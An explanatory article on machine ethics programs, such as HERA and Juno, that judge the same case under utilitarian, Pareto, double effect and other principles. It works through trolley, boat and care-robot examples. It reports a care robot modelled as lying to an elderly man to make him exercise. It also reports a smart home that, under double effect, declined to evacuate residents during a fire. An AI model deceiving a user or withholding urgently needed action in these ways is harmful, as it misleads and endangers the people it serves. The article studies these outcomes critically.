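# Machine ethics reasoners that apply several ethical theories to the same case

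## What these systems do and the ethical theories they encode

Researchers in machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, try to build programs that can judge whether an action is morally acceptable. Most of these programs follow a single ethical theory. A smaller group, the multi-theory reasoners, evaluate the same case under two or more theories and give a separate verdict for each.

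The runaway trolley shows how this works. A trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can throw a switch that diverts it to a sidetrack, where it will kill one. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, published in 2017, ran this case through HERA (from "hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a software library from the University of Freiburg and the Technical University of Denmark. HERA's utilitarian module permits throwing the switch and forbids standing by, because one death is less bad than five. Its Pareto module permits both, since whatever the bystander does, somebody dies who would otherwise have lived. The module for the principle of double effect permits throwing the switch, because the one death is a side effect of the rescue. For standing by it returns "not applicable", on the ground that doing nothing, as HERA models it, has no direct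 consequences. (The paper is not quite consistent here: its table has "not applicable", while a passage in the text counts refraining as permissible.)

The input to such a program is a formal description of the case, which a person usually writes by hand. HERA's version, the causal agency model, lists the available actions and their possible consequences, the equations that link them, what the agent intends by each action, and a number for how good or bad each item is. In the trolley case, the one death counts −1 and the five deaths −5. As *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) explains, the user writes this model and a Python package checks it against the formulas of a principle. The package returns a verdict, permissible or impermissible, with a record of which conditions the action met or violated. The user can apply another theory to the same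 model by changing the principle.

*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) describes the other well-known system of this kind, which was built in Paris. The system likewise marks each action as permissible or impermissible under each theory, and its designers leave open what the agent then does with the results.

### The theories in plain words

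Philosophers commonly sort ethical theories into consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates all three with a scene in which teenagers harass an old man on the subway and a woman comes to his aid. A consequentialist approves because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement. A deontologist approves because people have a duty to help those in distress, and a virtue ethicist approves because the woman showed courage and benevolence. They approve of the same act for different reasons, so theories that reach the same verdict may agree on little else.

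Utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, holds that the right action is the one with the best total outcome for everyone affected. Utilitarians disagree about what goes into the total. In *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, Rautenbach and Keet (2020) write that Jeremy Bentham counted happiness, and that later utilitarians turned to the satisfaction of preferences after critics called the word "happiness" vague. Some utilitarians apply the test to each act and others to general rules, but nearly all the consequentialist programs that Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed apply it to acts.

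Duty-based ethics, or deontology, judges an action at least partly by a feature of the action itself, usually a duty or prohibition that it falls under. If lying is wrong, a lie that does some good is still wrong. Berreby and colleagues describe the difference between consequentialism and deontology as one of priority. A consequentialist must first decide what is good and can then call actions right to the extent that they bring it about, whereas for a deontologist an action can be wrong even if it produces the most good.

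Programmers have tried harder to encode Immanuel Kant's ethics than any other duty-based theory. One of its two main formulas is to act only on rules that everyone could follow. The other, the ends principle, is never to treat a person merely as a means but always also as an end. The ends principle can be read in more than one way, and different readings lead to different programs.

The principle of double effect applies to actions that do both good and harm. It permits harm as an unintended and proportionate side effect, but never as a goal or a means. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis, 2024) notes that the principle has its roots in Catholic theology. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in a 1967 paper on abortion and double effect.

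The Pareto principle, which comes from economics, permits every option that no alternative dominates. One option dominates another if it improves matters in some respect and worsens them in none. The principle never allows one person's gain to offset another's loss, so it often permits every option. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that it is not strictly a moral theory. Lindner and colleagues defend its place in HERA with a psychological study in which the cases that people rated morally difficult were exactly those where the Pareto and utilitarian principles disagreed.

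HERA also contains a do-no-harm principle, which rules out causing harm, whatever good comes with it. The 2017 paper lists this principle among those implemented but gives no formula for it.

### From a theory to a principle

Each module encodes a principle, a rule drawn from an ethical theory and precise enough to determine which actions are permissible. Theories contain unsettled questions and have rival interpretations, so no program runs utilitarianism or Kantianism as such, and one theory can supply several principles. HERA's utilitarian principle permits an option if no alternative has a higher total utility. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) derives a different rule from utilitarianism, under which the agent must be able to rationally believe that its action creates at least as much utility as any *ethical* action open to it. If the option with the highest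 total utility requires breaking another moral rule, HERA's principle permits only that option, while the 2019 rule excludes it from the comparison regardless of its utility.

Turning a concept such as "means" into a computable rule can change how it applies to a case. Rautenbach and Keet worked through a trolley case under four theories, on paper and without a running program. In the case, an automatic track system can divert a train from five people towards one maintenance worker. Utilitarianism recommends the switch, and so does egoism, which they adapted to the interests of the railway company, because five deaths would bring worse publicity than one. Divine command theory, which they base on the Ten Commandments, forbids it as killing. Kantianism forbids it because, they argue, it uses the worker as a means to saving lives. HERA's double effect module tests a closely related question,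 whether the harm is a means to the good, and the result is that it is not. The diverted trolley would still have missed the five if the person on the sidetrack had survived, so the death did not bring about the rescue. This test may not capture what Kant meant by treating someone as a means, but it is explicit and anyone can rerun it.

A modeller who uses formal principles may still face value uncertainty, which is doubt about how good or bad consequences are. For example, they may not know how much people mind a false belief, or whether one outcome is worse than another. Even after settling those values, they may face moral uncertainty, which is doubt about which ethical theory is right. They may not know, for instance, whether to follow the utilitarian principle or the principle of double effect. Usage varies in the literature. Lindner and colleagues use the heading "moral uncertainty"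 for a section about a robot that has to learn what humans value. In the terms used here, that section concerns value uncertainty, since the principles themselves are never in doubt.

### From one theory to several

The early programs implemented one theory each. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen presented two of them in 2004. Their program Jeremy prompts the user for the available actions and, for each person affected, a rough amount of pleasure and its likelihood, then returns the action with the greatest net pleasure. Their program W.D. follows the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties and that a weightier duty can override any of them. The user scores how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, and the program picks the action with the highest weighted sum. W.D. weighs several duties, but they all belong to one theory, and the program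 returns a single answer.

*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes parallel work in formal logic. Tom Powers examined how a machine might test rules against Kant's categorical imperative, but implemented nothing. Luís Moniz Pereira and co-authors wrote logic programs for double effect. Another project described in the paper came closer to comparing ethical theories. The researchers imagined a hospital in which one robot could end a patient's life support so that his organs save five others, and a second robot could delay another patient's costly pain medication to save resources. They formalised several ethical codes, from a harshly utilitarian one under which the robots do both to a benevolent one under which they do neither, and queried each with a theorem prover to choose which code should govern the robots.

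In *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (2007), Jean-Gabriel Ganascia encoded three ethical traditions in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which rules may have exceptions. He chose the method because many people treat moral rules as holding by default. A rule can state that a conclusion follows if certain facts hold and certain others cannot be shown. A solver then computes the answer sets, the consistent sets of conclusions that the rules allow, of which there may be one, several or none.

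His test case comes from an eighteenth-century dispute between Kant and the French writer Benjamin Constant over whether you may lie to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding.

The Aristotelian program selects the least unjust action by comparing the worst consequences of each. When Ganascia specified only that lying and murder are both bad, the speaker lied in half of the answer sets and told the truth, which leads to the murder, in the other half. Adding a line stating that a lie is better than a murder removed every answer set in which the speaker told the truth. The program therefore gave the expected answer only after Ganascia added a preference that nothing in the theory as encoded justifies.

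The Kantian program tests rules instead of ranking outcomes. Everyone else may adopt any rule the speaker adopts, and the program rejects any set of rules under which nobody could be trusted. A right to lie fails this test, so the speaker must tell the truth and the friend dies. The program does allow for an individual liar. If a man called Peter lies to prevent murders, the speaker stops trusting Peter but still trusts everyone else.

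Constant held that principles vary in how specific they are, and that one should apply the principle that best fits the situation. The general principle is that people should tell the truth, but a more specific one makes an exception for listeners who do not deserve it. Every answer set of this program contains the lie. Ganascia sees an advantage in not having to state that lying is better than denouncing a friend. The advantage is smaller than it looks, because the rule for who deserves the truth still depends on a ranking of what is worse than what.

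Ganascia's (2007) stated aim in *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming*, the journal version, is to compare ethical theories rigorously, using solvers to derive their consequences automatically. However, the three programs do not all describe the case in quite the same way. For Kant, a statement is a public act and needs only a speaker. Constant's theory also needs a listener, so Ganascia rewrote the relevant terms to add one. Part of the difference between the verdicts might therefore come from the description rather than the theory.

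Ten years later the Paris group built its design around a shared description of the case. Berreby and colleagues criticised earlier programs for having the moral answer written in by the programmer. They observed that in Pereira's work the programmer states that a given action amounts to intentional killing, and the program merely applies a ban on it. Each new dilemma then needs a new program, and there is no way to compare theories. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (2015) had already applied the group's general model of causation to the trolley problem and double effect. The 2017 framework starts with an account of events and causes that contains no ethics, then adds two exchangeable layers, one for what is good and one for what is right. HERA appeared in the same year with a different formalism but much the same idea, and its developers added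 Kant's ends principle in 2018.

### How rare such systems are

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases and followed up related work, finding 49 papers that describe 48 ethical machines. About half of the machines draw on one type of theory. The survey sorts those that involve more than one into hybrids, which may or may not have a dominant theory, and configurable frameworks.

| Class in the survey | What it means | Entries |
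|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, one theory dominant | A second theory helps out, for instance by maximising utility when duties conflict | 7 |
| Hybrid, dominance undefined | Several theories are present and none has priority | 5 |
| Configurable | A framework in which the person who implements it picks the theory | 4 |

HERA and the Paris framework are among the five hybrids without a dominant theory, and Ganascia's lying programs are among the four configurable systems. The label "hybrid" fits HERA poorly in one respect, because its modules do not combine to produce a joint judgement. Tolmeijer and colleagues acknowledge the open problem of what should happen when the theories in such a system conflict. They were surprised to find so little work of this kind after earlier calls for it, and saw no sign that it was increasing. Rautenbach and Keet seem to have missed the existing work, since they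 stated in the same year as the survey that all designs so far had used at most one ethical theory, although HERA and the Paris framework had used several three years earlier.

A few related systems have appeared since. The Juno system, which Dennis discusses with the example of a smart home that would not evacuate, allows several ethical theories. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) presents a system of debating agents in which the user can set the adjudicator's ethical framework. *Incoherent by Design* (2026) examines whether a language model can apply even one ethical stance coherently when the prompt varies and the moral conflict stays the same. A formula in HERA always returns the same verdict for the same model of a situation, although two people may model that situation differently.

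Lindner and colleagues give three reasons why a robot should have several ethical principles. A plan that is acceptable under several principles might be acceptable to more people. When the principles disagree, the robot can signal uncertainty, hesitate, and ask humans what they think is right. Designers can also give robots different personalities by building different moral views into them. Lindner and colleagues connect these reasons to a broader claim that developers of ethical machines need to integrate multiple moral theories "rather than trying to pick 'the right one'". They want to investigate this claim with IMMANUEL, a robot with a face and upper body that runs HERA and explains its verdicts aloud.

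## The causal model that every theory reads

All of HERA's principles use the same causal agency model, which is a simplified version of the causal models that the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern developed. The main simplification is that every variable is boolean, or either true or false. The model can represent whether someone dies, but not a 30 per cent risk of death.

### The six components

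Lindner and colleagues write the model as M = (A, C, F, I, u, W).

- A is the set of actions open to the agent. Doing nothing counts as an action and has its own variable.
- C is the set of possible consequences.
- F contains one structural equation for each consequence, a rule that fixes whether it occurs, given the actions and the other consequences.
- I lists, for each action, what the agent intends by performing it.
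- u assigns a whole number to each action and consequence, positive for good and negative for bad. The absence of a consequence can have a utility too.
- W is the set of options. In each option exactly one action is true and the rest are false.

The intentions for an action must include the action itself and must not contradict each other. Everything else the agent intends by the action must be something the action causally influences.

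The equations must not form a loop. Suppose one equation makes the driver panic exactly when the passenger does, and another makes the passenger panic exactly when the driver does. Both equations hold if both people panic and also if neither does, so they do not determine what happens. If the second equation instead made the passenger panic exactly when the driver stays calm, no combination of values would satisfy both equations.

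Without loops in the model, HERA can compute the values in order. The chosen option fixes which action is true. HERA then computes level one, the consequences that depend only on actions. Next it computes level two, the consequences that also depend on level-one consequences, and it continues level by level until every consequence has exactly one value.

### Three cases

The 2017 paper models three dilemmas: the runaway trolley, an overloaded boat and a care robot that lies. In the table, := means "is true exactly when", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The last row gives the intentions for the first action in each case.

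| | Trolley | Boat | Care robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | *switch*, *refrain* | *throw*, *refrain* | *lie*, *refrain* |
| Equations | *one dies* := *switch*; *five die* := ¬*switch* | *sinks* := ¬*throw*; *man dies* := *throw* ∨ *sinks*; *three die* := *sinks* | *false belief* := *lie*; *motivated* := *false belief*; *exercises* := *motivated*; *healthy* := *exercises* |
| Utilities | *one dies* −1, ¬*one dies* +1; *five die* −5, ¬*five die* +5 | *man dies* −1, ¬*man dies* +1; *three die* −3, ¬*three die* +3 | *false belief* −1; *healthy* +5, ¬*healthy* −5 |
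| Intentions | *switch*, ¬*five die* | *throw*, ¬*three die* | *lie*, *healthy* |

In the trolley case both consequences are on level one. The positive utilities for survival do not change which option has the higher total, but they matter for the principle of double effect, which requires the agent to intend something good. Apart from throwing the switch, the bystander intends only that five people do not die. If that had a utility of zero, the module would forbid throwing the switch.

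An overloaded boat is about to sink. If the crew throws the biggest man into the sea, the boat stays afloat and the other three people live. The big man dies in both options, either alone in the sea or with everyone else when the boat sinks, so the modeller cannot copy the trolley equations. Instead, *man dies* is true if *throw* or *sinks* is true. If the crew throws him, *sinks* is false, *man dies* is true because of *throw*, and *three die* is false. If the crew refrains, *sinks*, *man dies* and *three die* are all true.

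The care robot has to get an elderly man, Mr Smith, to exercise and eat well. He is unmotivated, so the robot falsely tells him that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails. He believes this, starts exercising and becomes healthy. This gives a causal chain of four levels. The harm of the lie is the false belief, which has a value of −1. Lindner and colleagues mention that modellers who think lying is wrong in itself could instead attach the −1 to the action *lie*.

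### Interventions and the but-for test

Some principles depend on what caused what. To check whether x caused y in a given option, HERA uses an intervention, which is a forced change to one variable that overrides the variable's own equation. The check has three steps.

1. It checks that x and y are both true in that option.
2. It sets x to false, whatever the equation for x would give.
3. It recomputes the other variables from their equations. If y is now false, x is a but-for cause of y.

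(The 2017 definition is loosely worded. Read literally, it leaves every other variable at its old value, so that nothing could cause anything except itself. The later version by Lindner and Möllney, in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, replaces only the equation of x, and the lying case works only on that reading.)

If the robot lies, Mr Smith has a false belief and good health. Setting *false belief* to false while keeping the lie in place makes *motivated* false, which in turn makes *exercises* and then *healthy* false. The false belief is therefore a but-for cause of his health, which is why the double effect module forbids the lie. But in the trolley case, the one death is not a but-for cause of the rescue.

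HERA also uses the test to define the "direct consequences" of an action as all the consequences of which the action is a but-for cause. The word "direct" is misleading, because Mr Smith's health counts as a direct consequence of the lie even though it comes at the end of a four-step chain.

### The man in the boat

The test gives a stranger result for the boat, where the throw is not a but-for cause of the man's death and his death is not a direct consequence of the throw. The crew throws the man overboard and he dies, so *throw* and *man dies* are both true. HERA then sets *throw* to false. The boat sinks, because *sinks* := ¬*throw*, and *sinks* makes *man dies* true again through the man's equation, so he dies with or without the throw.

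Most people would say that the crew killed him. Philosophers use the terms overdetermination or preemption for cases like this, where something brings about an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced. Halpern has a wider definition of cause for such cases. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives the idea behind it, which is that A causes B if A is a but-for cause of B under some suitable condition. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version in which the condition is that some variables are held at their actual values. In the boat case, *sinks* is held at false because the boat actually stayed afloat. If *throw* is also set to false, nothing kills the man, so the throw is a cause of his death after all.

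Lindner and colleagues consider Halpern's wider definitions irrelevant to their paper, and for the verdicts they report, they are correct. They defend the double effect verdict, which permits the throw, by pointing out that the throw is not a but-for cause of the death. The verdict does not need this defence. The principle forbids an act if something bad serves as a means to something good, and *man dies* appears in no equation but its own, so it cannot be a means to anything under either the but-for test or Halpern's definitions. Counting the death among the direct consequences would not change the verdict either, since three survivors outweigh it.

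Lindner and Möllney supply the formula for HERA's do-no-harm principle, which the 2017 paper left out. An action is permissible if it is not a but-for cause of any bad consequence. In the boat case, this permits throwing a man into the sea to drown, whereas the same principle forbids it under Halpern's wider definition of cause. The but-for test builds into the program the unstated view that harming people means making them worse off. Someone might defend the test on that view, because the man is no worse off than he would have been.

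The developers had no standard definition of actual causation to adopt instead. According to *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025), researchers still disagree considerably about actual causation, because examples that support one formalism often count against another. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) gives another definition, meant for complex causal cases in ethical decisions, in a formalism that allows simultaneous events.

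### What each principle uses

The principles share a model, but each uses only part of it. The table includes Lindner and Möllney's "deontological principle", which permits any action that is not bad in itself.

| Principle | Compares options? | Utilities | Uses intentions? | Uses the but-for test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes | Total over consequences | No | No |
| Pareto | Yes | Whether each consequence is good or bad | No | No |
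| Double effect | No | Of the action and its consequences | Yes | Yes |
| Do-no-harm | No | Which consequences are bad | No | Yes |
| Deontological | No | Of the action only | No | No |

Kant's ends principle needs a model extended with persons, and information about whom each action and consequence affects.

A mistake in the model therefore affects only some verdicts. If the modeller misjudges what the bystander intends, only the double effect verdict can change. Raising the five deaths to fifty makes no difference to the Pareto principle, which depends only on whether each consequence is good or bad. It also matters where the modeller attaches the −1 for lying. Attaching it to the action makes the deontological principle forbid the lie but doesn't affect the utilitarian module, which adds up only the values of consequences. Attaching it to the false belief changes the utilitarian total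 and has no effect on the deontological principle.

### What the modeller has to decide

The modeller stipulates the utilities and intentions. In the boat model, the crew intends to save three people and does not intend the man's death. Nothing in HERA favours this description over one that adds *man dies* to the intentions, which a modeller might add if they think nobody can throw a man into the open sea without intending him to drown. With that addition, the double effect module would forbid the throw.

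Inaction is more problematic because HERA has a variable for refraining but never uses it in an equation, so refraining is never a but-for cause of anything. If the bystander refrains and HERA then sets *refrain* to false, *switch* is still false and the five still die. Lindner and Möllney explain that this is how the model separates causing harm from letting it happen. In their example, a trolley case with one person on each track, the do-no-harm principle forbids pulling the lever and permits refraining, although one person dies either way.

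HERA's distinction between doing and allowing depends on a convention for writing equations. Suppose the modeller had written *five die* := *refrain* instead of *five die* := ¬*switch*. Both equations give the same outcomes, since the bystander either throws the switch or refrains. But with the new equation, refraining becomes a but-for cause of the five deaths, and the do-no-harm principle forbids it. Throwing the switch also stops being a cause of the rescue, because setting *switch* to false leaves *refrain* false as well. In that impossible situation, where the bystander neither acts nor refrains, nobody on the main track dies.

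The convention does not match how people talk about omissions either. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Janet is responsible for oiling the machines in a factory and forgets one. Kate, who works in human resources and knows how to oil it, notices but does nothing, and the machine breaks down. Most of the people whose judgements underlie the benchmark said that Kate's failure to oil the machine caused the breakdown.

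Even a model that looks right can produce a bad verdict. Dennis reports a case from Juno, a reimplementation of HERA for software agents. A smart home can turn on the lights and try to evacuate its residents. There is a fire at night, and the model contains these equations, where ∧ means "and":

- *lights on* := *turn on lights*
- *people can see* := *lights on* ∨ *daylight*
- *people leave* := *evacuation attempt* ∧ *people can see*
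- *people are safe* := *people leave* ∨ ¬*danger in house*

Safety has a utility of 10, and lit lamps have a utility of −1 because they use electricity. The developers expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone, but under the principle of double effect it did not. People needed the lights to see, leave and reach safety, so the house would have used a slightly bad means to a good end. The principle forbids that however small the harm.

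Dennis is now inclined to treat the use of electricity as another consequence of the lights being on. The −1 would then belong to a variable that causes nothing else, and the evacuation would pass. Both versions have the same facts and total utility. The developers of Juno had earlier failed to agree on a satisfactory solution. Dennis uses the case to argue against the view that a program is correct once the people affected have approved its values. Each line of the model looks reasonable, Dennis argues, but many people would not have seen what the lines imply together.

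### Keeping the model right as circumstances change

A causal model written for one situation may be wrong when the situation changes. The survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) criticises HERA because a person has to create the causal models in advance and the agent cannot revise them when it gets new information. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues presented Juno as a partial remedy in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021).

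Their method attaches changes to conditions. A context specification consists of a guard, a logical formula such as "it is night", and an update that applies whenever the guard is true. In one example, a smart home gains a utility of 1 from switching off a light. Poor visibility has a utility of −10 during the day and the evening but 0 at night, when people are asleep. In the evening, switching off the light would leave people in the dark, for a total utility of −9, so the house leaves the light on. At night the total is +1, so the house switches the light off. It also does so during the day, because daylight keeps visibility good.

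In each cycle, Juno takes in new information, draws inferences from it, restores a default model, and applies every update whose guard is true. It then builds a HERA model from the result, determines which actions are permissible, and carries out one of them, or does nothing if none is permissible. Two contexts that can hold at the same time must not assign different utilities to the same consequence, because the result would then depend on the order of the updates.

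The developers also found that users had difficulty stating the goals of each action, since this requires a good grasp of the causal network. Juno's users therefore state only the goals of the whole system. A consequence counts as a goal of an action if it is a system goal and the action is a but-for cause of it. This saves the user some work, but it creates the same problem for goals as in the boat case, because no action can have a desired outcome as its goal if that outcome would have come about anyway.

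Updates can change utilities, goals, background facts and effects on people, but not the equations, so the survey's objection still applies to the causal part of the model.

To guard against bad updates, Dennis and colleagues use model checking, which examines every possible run of a program for violations of a stated property. Their property is that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it will eventually try to evacuate the house. The checker examined all combinations and sequences of contexts and proved the property for a utilitarian agent and a Kantian agent. When a property fails, such a checker can return the sequence of events that violates it, which helps the user find the faulty update.

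The proof starts from the agent's belief in a fire, so it leaves out fires that the sensors miss. Each theory also needs its own proof. A proof for the utilitarian agent does not cover a double effect agent, and the smart home refused to evacuate when it applied double effect.

### Models written by language models

Writing causal models by hand is slow, so one option is to have a language model write them from a description in ordinary language. Research from 2025 and 2026 covers parts of this task.

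Zhang and colleagues come closest to the causal part. Their program has a language model extract the events from a short story and judge how each relates to the outcome, for instance whether it was necessary or sufficient. A fixed algorithm then decides whether people would call an event the cause. On 1,093 stories, the language models identified at least 91 per cent of the events correctly, but the final answers were right in only 65 to 72 per cent of cases. The same models were right in 59 to 65 per cent of cases without the program. Four human participants averaged 66 per cent on a sample of the stories, so the task is hard for people too. The language models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

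The program asks the language model directly whether one event caused another, without writing structural equations. Zhang and colleagues concede that a formal component should take over this step. HERA's model checker does that kind of work, but it requires those equations as input.

Other projects formalise the moral side of a case. *Principles2Plan* (2025) describes a prototype in which a language model, under human oversight, turns a broad principle such as beneficence into specific rules for a planning program. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), language models translate sentences into formal logic, and the test material includes 13 cases about euthanasia and 10 in which different moral principles conflict. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), the language model Gemma-4 31B extracts ethical dilemmas from a text and encodes the facts and two competing duties for a solver,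 a program that checks whether logical constraints can all be true together. The model is instructed to make the duties mutually exclusive where possible, so some of the conflict in the resulting formulas may come from the instructions rather than the text.

None of these systems produces a complete causal agency model with equations, utilities and intentions. Even if one did, the model would still need checking. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), a paper on translating reasoning problems into logic, warns of programs that run without error but misrepresent the problem. Its method discards translations that contradict themselves or leave the answer open, but the remaining ones can still be wrong. Both versions of the smart-home model would pass such a check, because each is consistent and yields a definite verdict.

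## Utilitarian, Pareto and double effect principles as formulas

Given a causal agency model, HERA reaches a verdict by checking whether a principle's formula is true of an option in the model, with no further moral input. Lindner and colleagues published three such formulas in 2017. They picked principles that give different answers for the trolley, the boat and the lying robot, so these cases do not show how often the principles would disagree in other cases.

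### The utilitarian principle

For an option w, let cons(w) contain everything that holds in w, meaning each consequence that occurs and the absence of each one that does not. The utility of such a set is the sum of the utilities of its members. Option w is permissible under the utilitarian principle if and only if

u(cons(w)) ≥ u(cons(v)) for every option v in W.

In other words, no alternative may have a higher total. Lindner and colleagues give the totals for the trolley case. The others follow from their models if items without a stated utility count as zero.

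| Case | Acting | Refraining |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley | −1 + 5 = +4 | +1 − 5 = −4 |
| Boat | −1 + 3 = +2 | −1 − 3 = −4 |
| Lying | −1 + 5 = +4 | −5 |

The principle permits acting and forbids refraining in all three cases. In the trolley case, the options differ by eight points although their death tolls differ by only four, because the model subtracts points for each death and adds points for each survival.

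Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that this principle, which ignores causes and intentions, lets an agent do considerable harm and use immoral means.

The utilitarian principle usually permits one option, but it permits several if they tie for the highest total utility. The University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics Hands-On Session*, a set of teaching slides on HERA, describes a robot built by Alan Winfield and colleagues. It protects people, played by other robots, by moving in front of them when they head for danger. If two of them are the same distance away, the robot may dither and save neither. If the two rescues have equal utility, the utilitarian principle permits either one and forbids dithering, but it gives the robot no way to choose between them.

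### The Pareto principle

Let good(w) be the members of cons(w) with positive utility and bad(w) those with negative utility. Lindner and colleagues write the definition with logical conjunctions, which amounts to the following in terms of sets. Option w dominates option v if and only if

1. good(w) contains every member of good(v);
2. good(w) has a member that good(v) lacks, or bad(v) has a member that bad(w) lacks;
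3. bad(v) contains every member of bad(w).

The first condition requires that switching from v to w loses nothing good, the second that it makes at least one improvement, and the third that it adds nothing bad. An option is permissible under the Pareto principle if no other option dominates it.

In the trolley case, the Pareto principle permits both throwing the switch and refraining, because neither dominates the other. Throwing the switch loses a good consequence (the one person's survival) and adds a bad one (that person's death). Refraining likewise loses the five people's survival and adds their deaths.

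It also permits both options in the lying case, but there only the third condition fails. Lying meets the first condition trivially, because the model gives no positive utility to the absence of a false belief and refraining therefore has no good consequences. Lying meets the second because it makes Mr Smith healthy, but fails the third because it adds a false belief. That one bad consequence, with a utility of −1, is enough to keep refraining permissible, even though Mr Smith's health makes a ten-point difference in utility.

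The boat case is the only one of the three in which one option dominates the other. If the crew refrains, everyone dies, so refraining has no good consequences. Throwing the big man overboard saves three people, and its only bad consequence, his death, also happens if the crew refrains. The Pareto principle therefore forbids refraining.

This verdict depends on using a single variable for the man's death, however he dies. If the modeller had copied the trolley equations, so that the man dies only if the crew throws him, refraining would appear to save him. Throwing him would then no longer dominate, and the Pareto principle would permit both options. The utilitarian verdict would stay the same, with totals of +2 and −2.

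### The principle of double effect

The third formula applies to an action a and its direct consequences, direct(a), which are the consequences of which a is a but-for cause. Here c ⇝ d means that c is a but-for cause of d. The action is permissible if and only if all five conditions hold:

1. u(a) ≥ 0. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. If the agent intends a consequence c in direct(a), then u(c) ≥ 0. The agent intends nothing bad.
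3. The agent intends at least one c in direct(a) with u(c) > 0. The agent intends something good.
4. There are no c and d in direct(a) such that c ⇝ d, u(c) < 0 and u(d) > 0. Nothing bad is a means to something good.
5. u(direct(a)) > 0. The good that the action causes outweighs the bad.

The next table applies the conditions to the first action in each case.

| Condition | Throw the switch | Throw the man | Lie |
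|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Act not bad | Holds (0) | Holds (0) | Holds (0) |
| 2. Nothing bad intended | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 3. Something good intended | Holds: five live (+5) | Holds: three live (+3) | Holds: health (+5) |
| 4. No bad means | Holds | Holds | Fails: the false belief causes his health |
| 5. Positive balance | Holds (+4) | Holds (+3) | Holds (+4) |

The lie fails only the fourth condition. No increase in the health benefit could change the verdict, because an action must meet every condition and only the fifth depends on amounts. The smart home that Dennis describes failed the same condition, even though evacuating had a balance of +9.

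If the modeller assigns the −1 to the act of lying instead of the false belief, the fourth condition holds and the first fails. The module still forbids the lie, but a robot that explains its decisions would then have to give the lying itself as the reason, instead of the use of a false belief as a means.

Throwing the man overboard meets the means condition because the rescue depends on getting rid of his weight, and his death contributes nothing to it. Since he would have drowned anyway, HERA also leaves his death out of the direct consequences, so the balance for the fifth condition is +3, whereas the utilitarian total is +2. This difference would matter if the boat held only the big man and one other passenger, with a death counting −1 and a survival +1. The balance would then be +1 and the module would permit the throw. If his death counted, the balance would be zero and the module would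 forbid it. In a trolley case with one person on each track, the balance for throwing the switch is also zero, so the module forbids it. Treating the two cases differently is defensible, since the man in the boat dies whatever the crew does, while the person on the sidetrack dies only if the switch is thrown.

The 2017 definition of a direct consequence mentions only variables, but the survival of the five is the negation of a variable. Under a literal reading, the only direct consequence of throwing the switch is one death. The third and fifth conditions then fail, and the module forbids throwing the switch. It would also forbid throwing the man overboard, which would have no direct consequences. The published verdicts follow only if negated variables also count as consequences. Lindner and colleagues must have meant this, because the bystander's intention in their model is a negated variable.

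The formula for the second condition, by contrast, permits too much. Stated in words, the condition forbids intending any negative consequence, so a crew that wants the big man dead may not throw him overboard. But the formula covers only direct consequences, and his death is not one of them, so taken literally it would permit the throw even if the crew intended to kill him.

### The verdicts, and the problem of refraining

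Lindner and colleagues summarise the results in a table.

| Principle | Throw the switch | Refrain | Throw the man | Refrain | Lie | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Permissible | Not applicable | Permissible | Not applicable | Forbidden | Not applicable |
| Pareto | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible | Permissible |

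The formulas yield every verdict in the utilitarian and Pareto rows and the double effect verdicts on acting. The three "not applicable" entries are harder to justify because Lindner and colleagues contradict them in the text, where they write that double effect permits refraining in the trolley case, and also in the lying case because refraining causes nothing.

Taken literally, the formula for the principle of double effect gives a third answer, which is that refraining is forbidden in all three cases. Refraining has no direct consequences, so it meets the second and fourth conditions trivially, and it meets the first as long as the act itself is not bad. It fails the third because it has no good consequence for the agent to intend. It also fails the fifth because the balance is zero and the formula requires more than zero.

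According to the passage on the trolley, the intentions are virtuous whether the bystander acts or refrains. HERA cannot represent a virtuous intention behind refraining, because an agent can intend only the action itself and what it influences, and *refrain* influences nothing. In the model, a bystander who refrains to spare the person on the sidetrack therefore has the same intentions as one who is not paying attention.

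The answer in the text has a good case behind it, because people use double effect to decide whether they may do something that causes harm, and an act that causes nothing hardly needs this justification. The do-no-harm principle works similarly in the Edinburgh slides, where an inactive agent always satisfies it because inactivity counts as neutral. For double effect, a programmer could add a rule that permits any neutral action without direct consequences.

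The choice matters most for the care robot. If refraining is permissible, the robot may leave Mr Smith alone. If refraining is forbidden or the principle does not apply to it, the robot has no option that the principle permits. An agent built like Juno, which does nothing when it finds no permissible action, would refrain anyway.

### How the principles disagree

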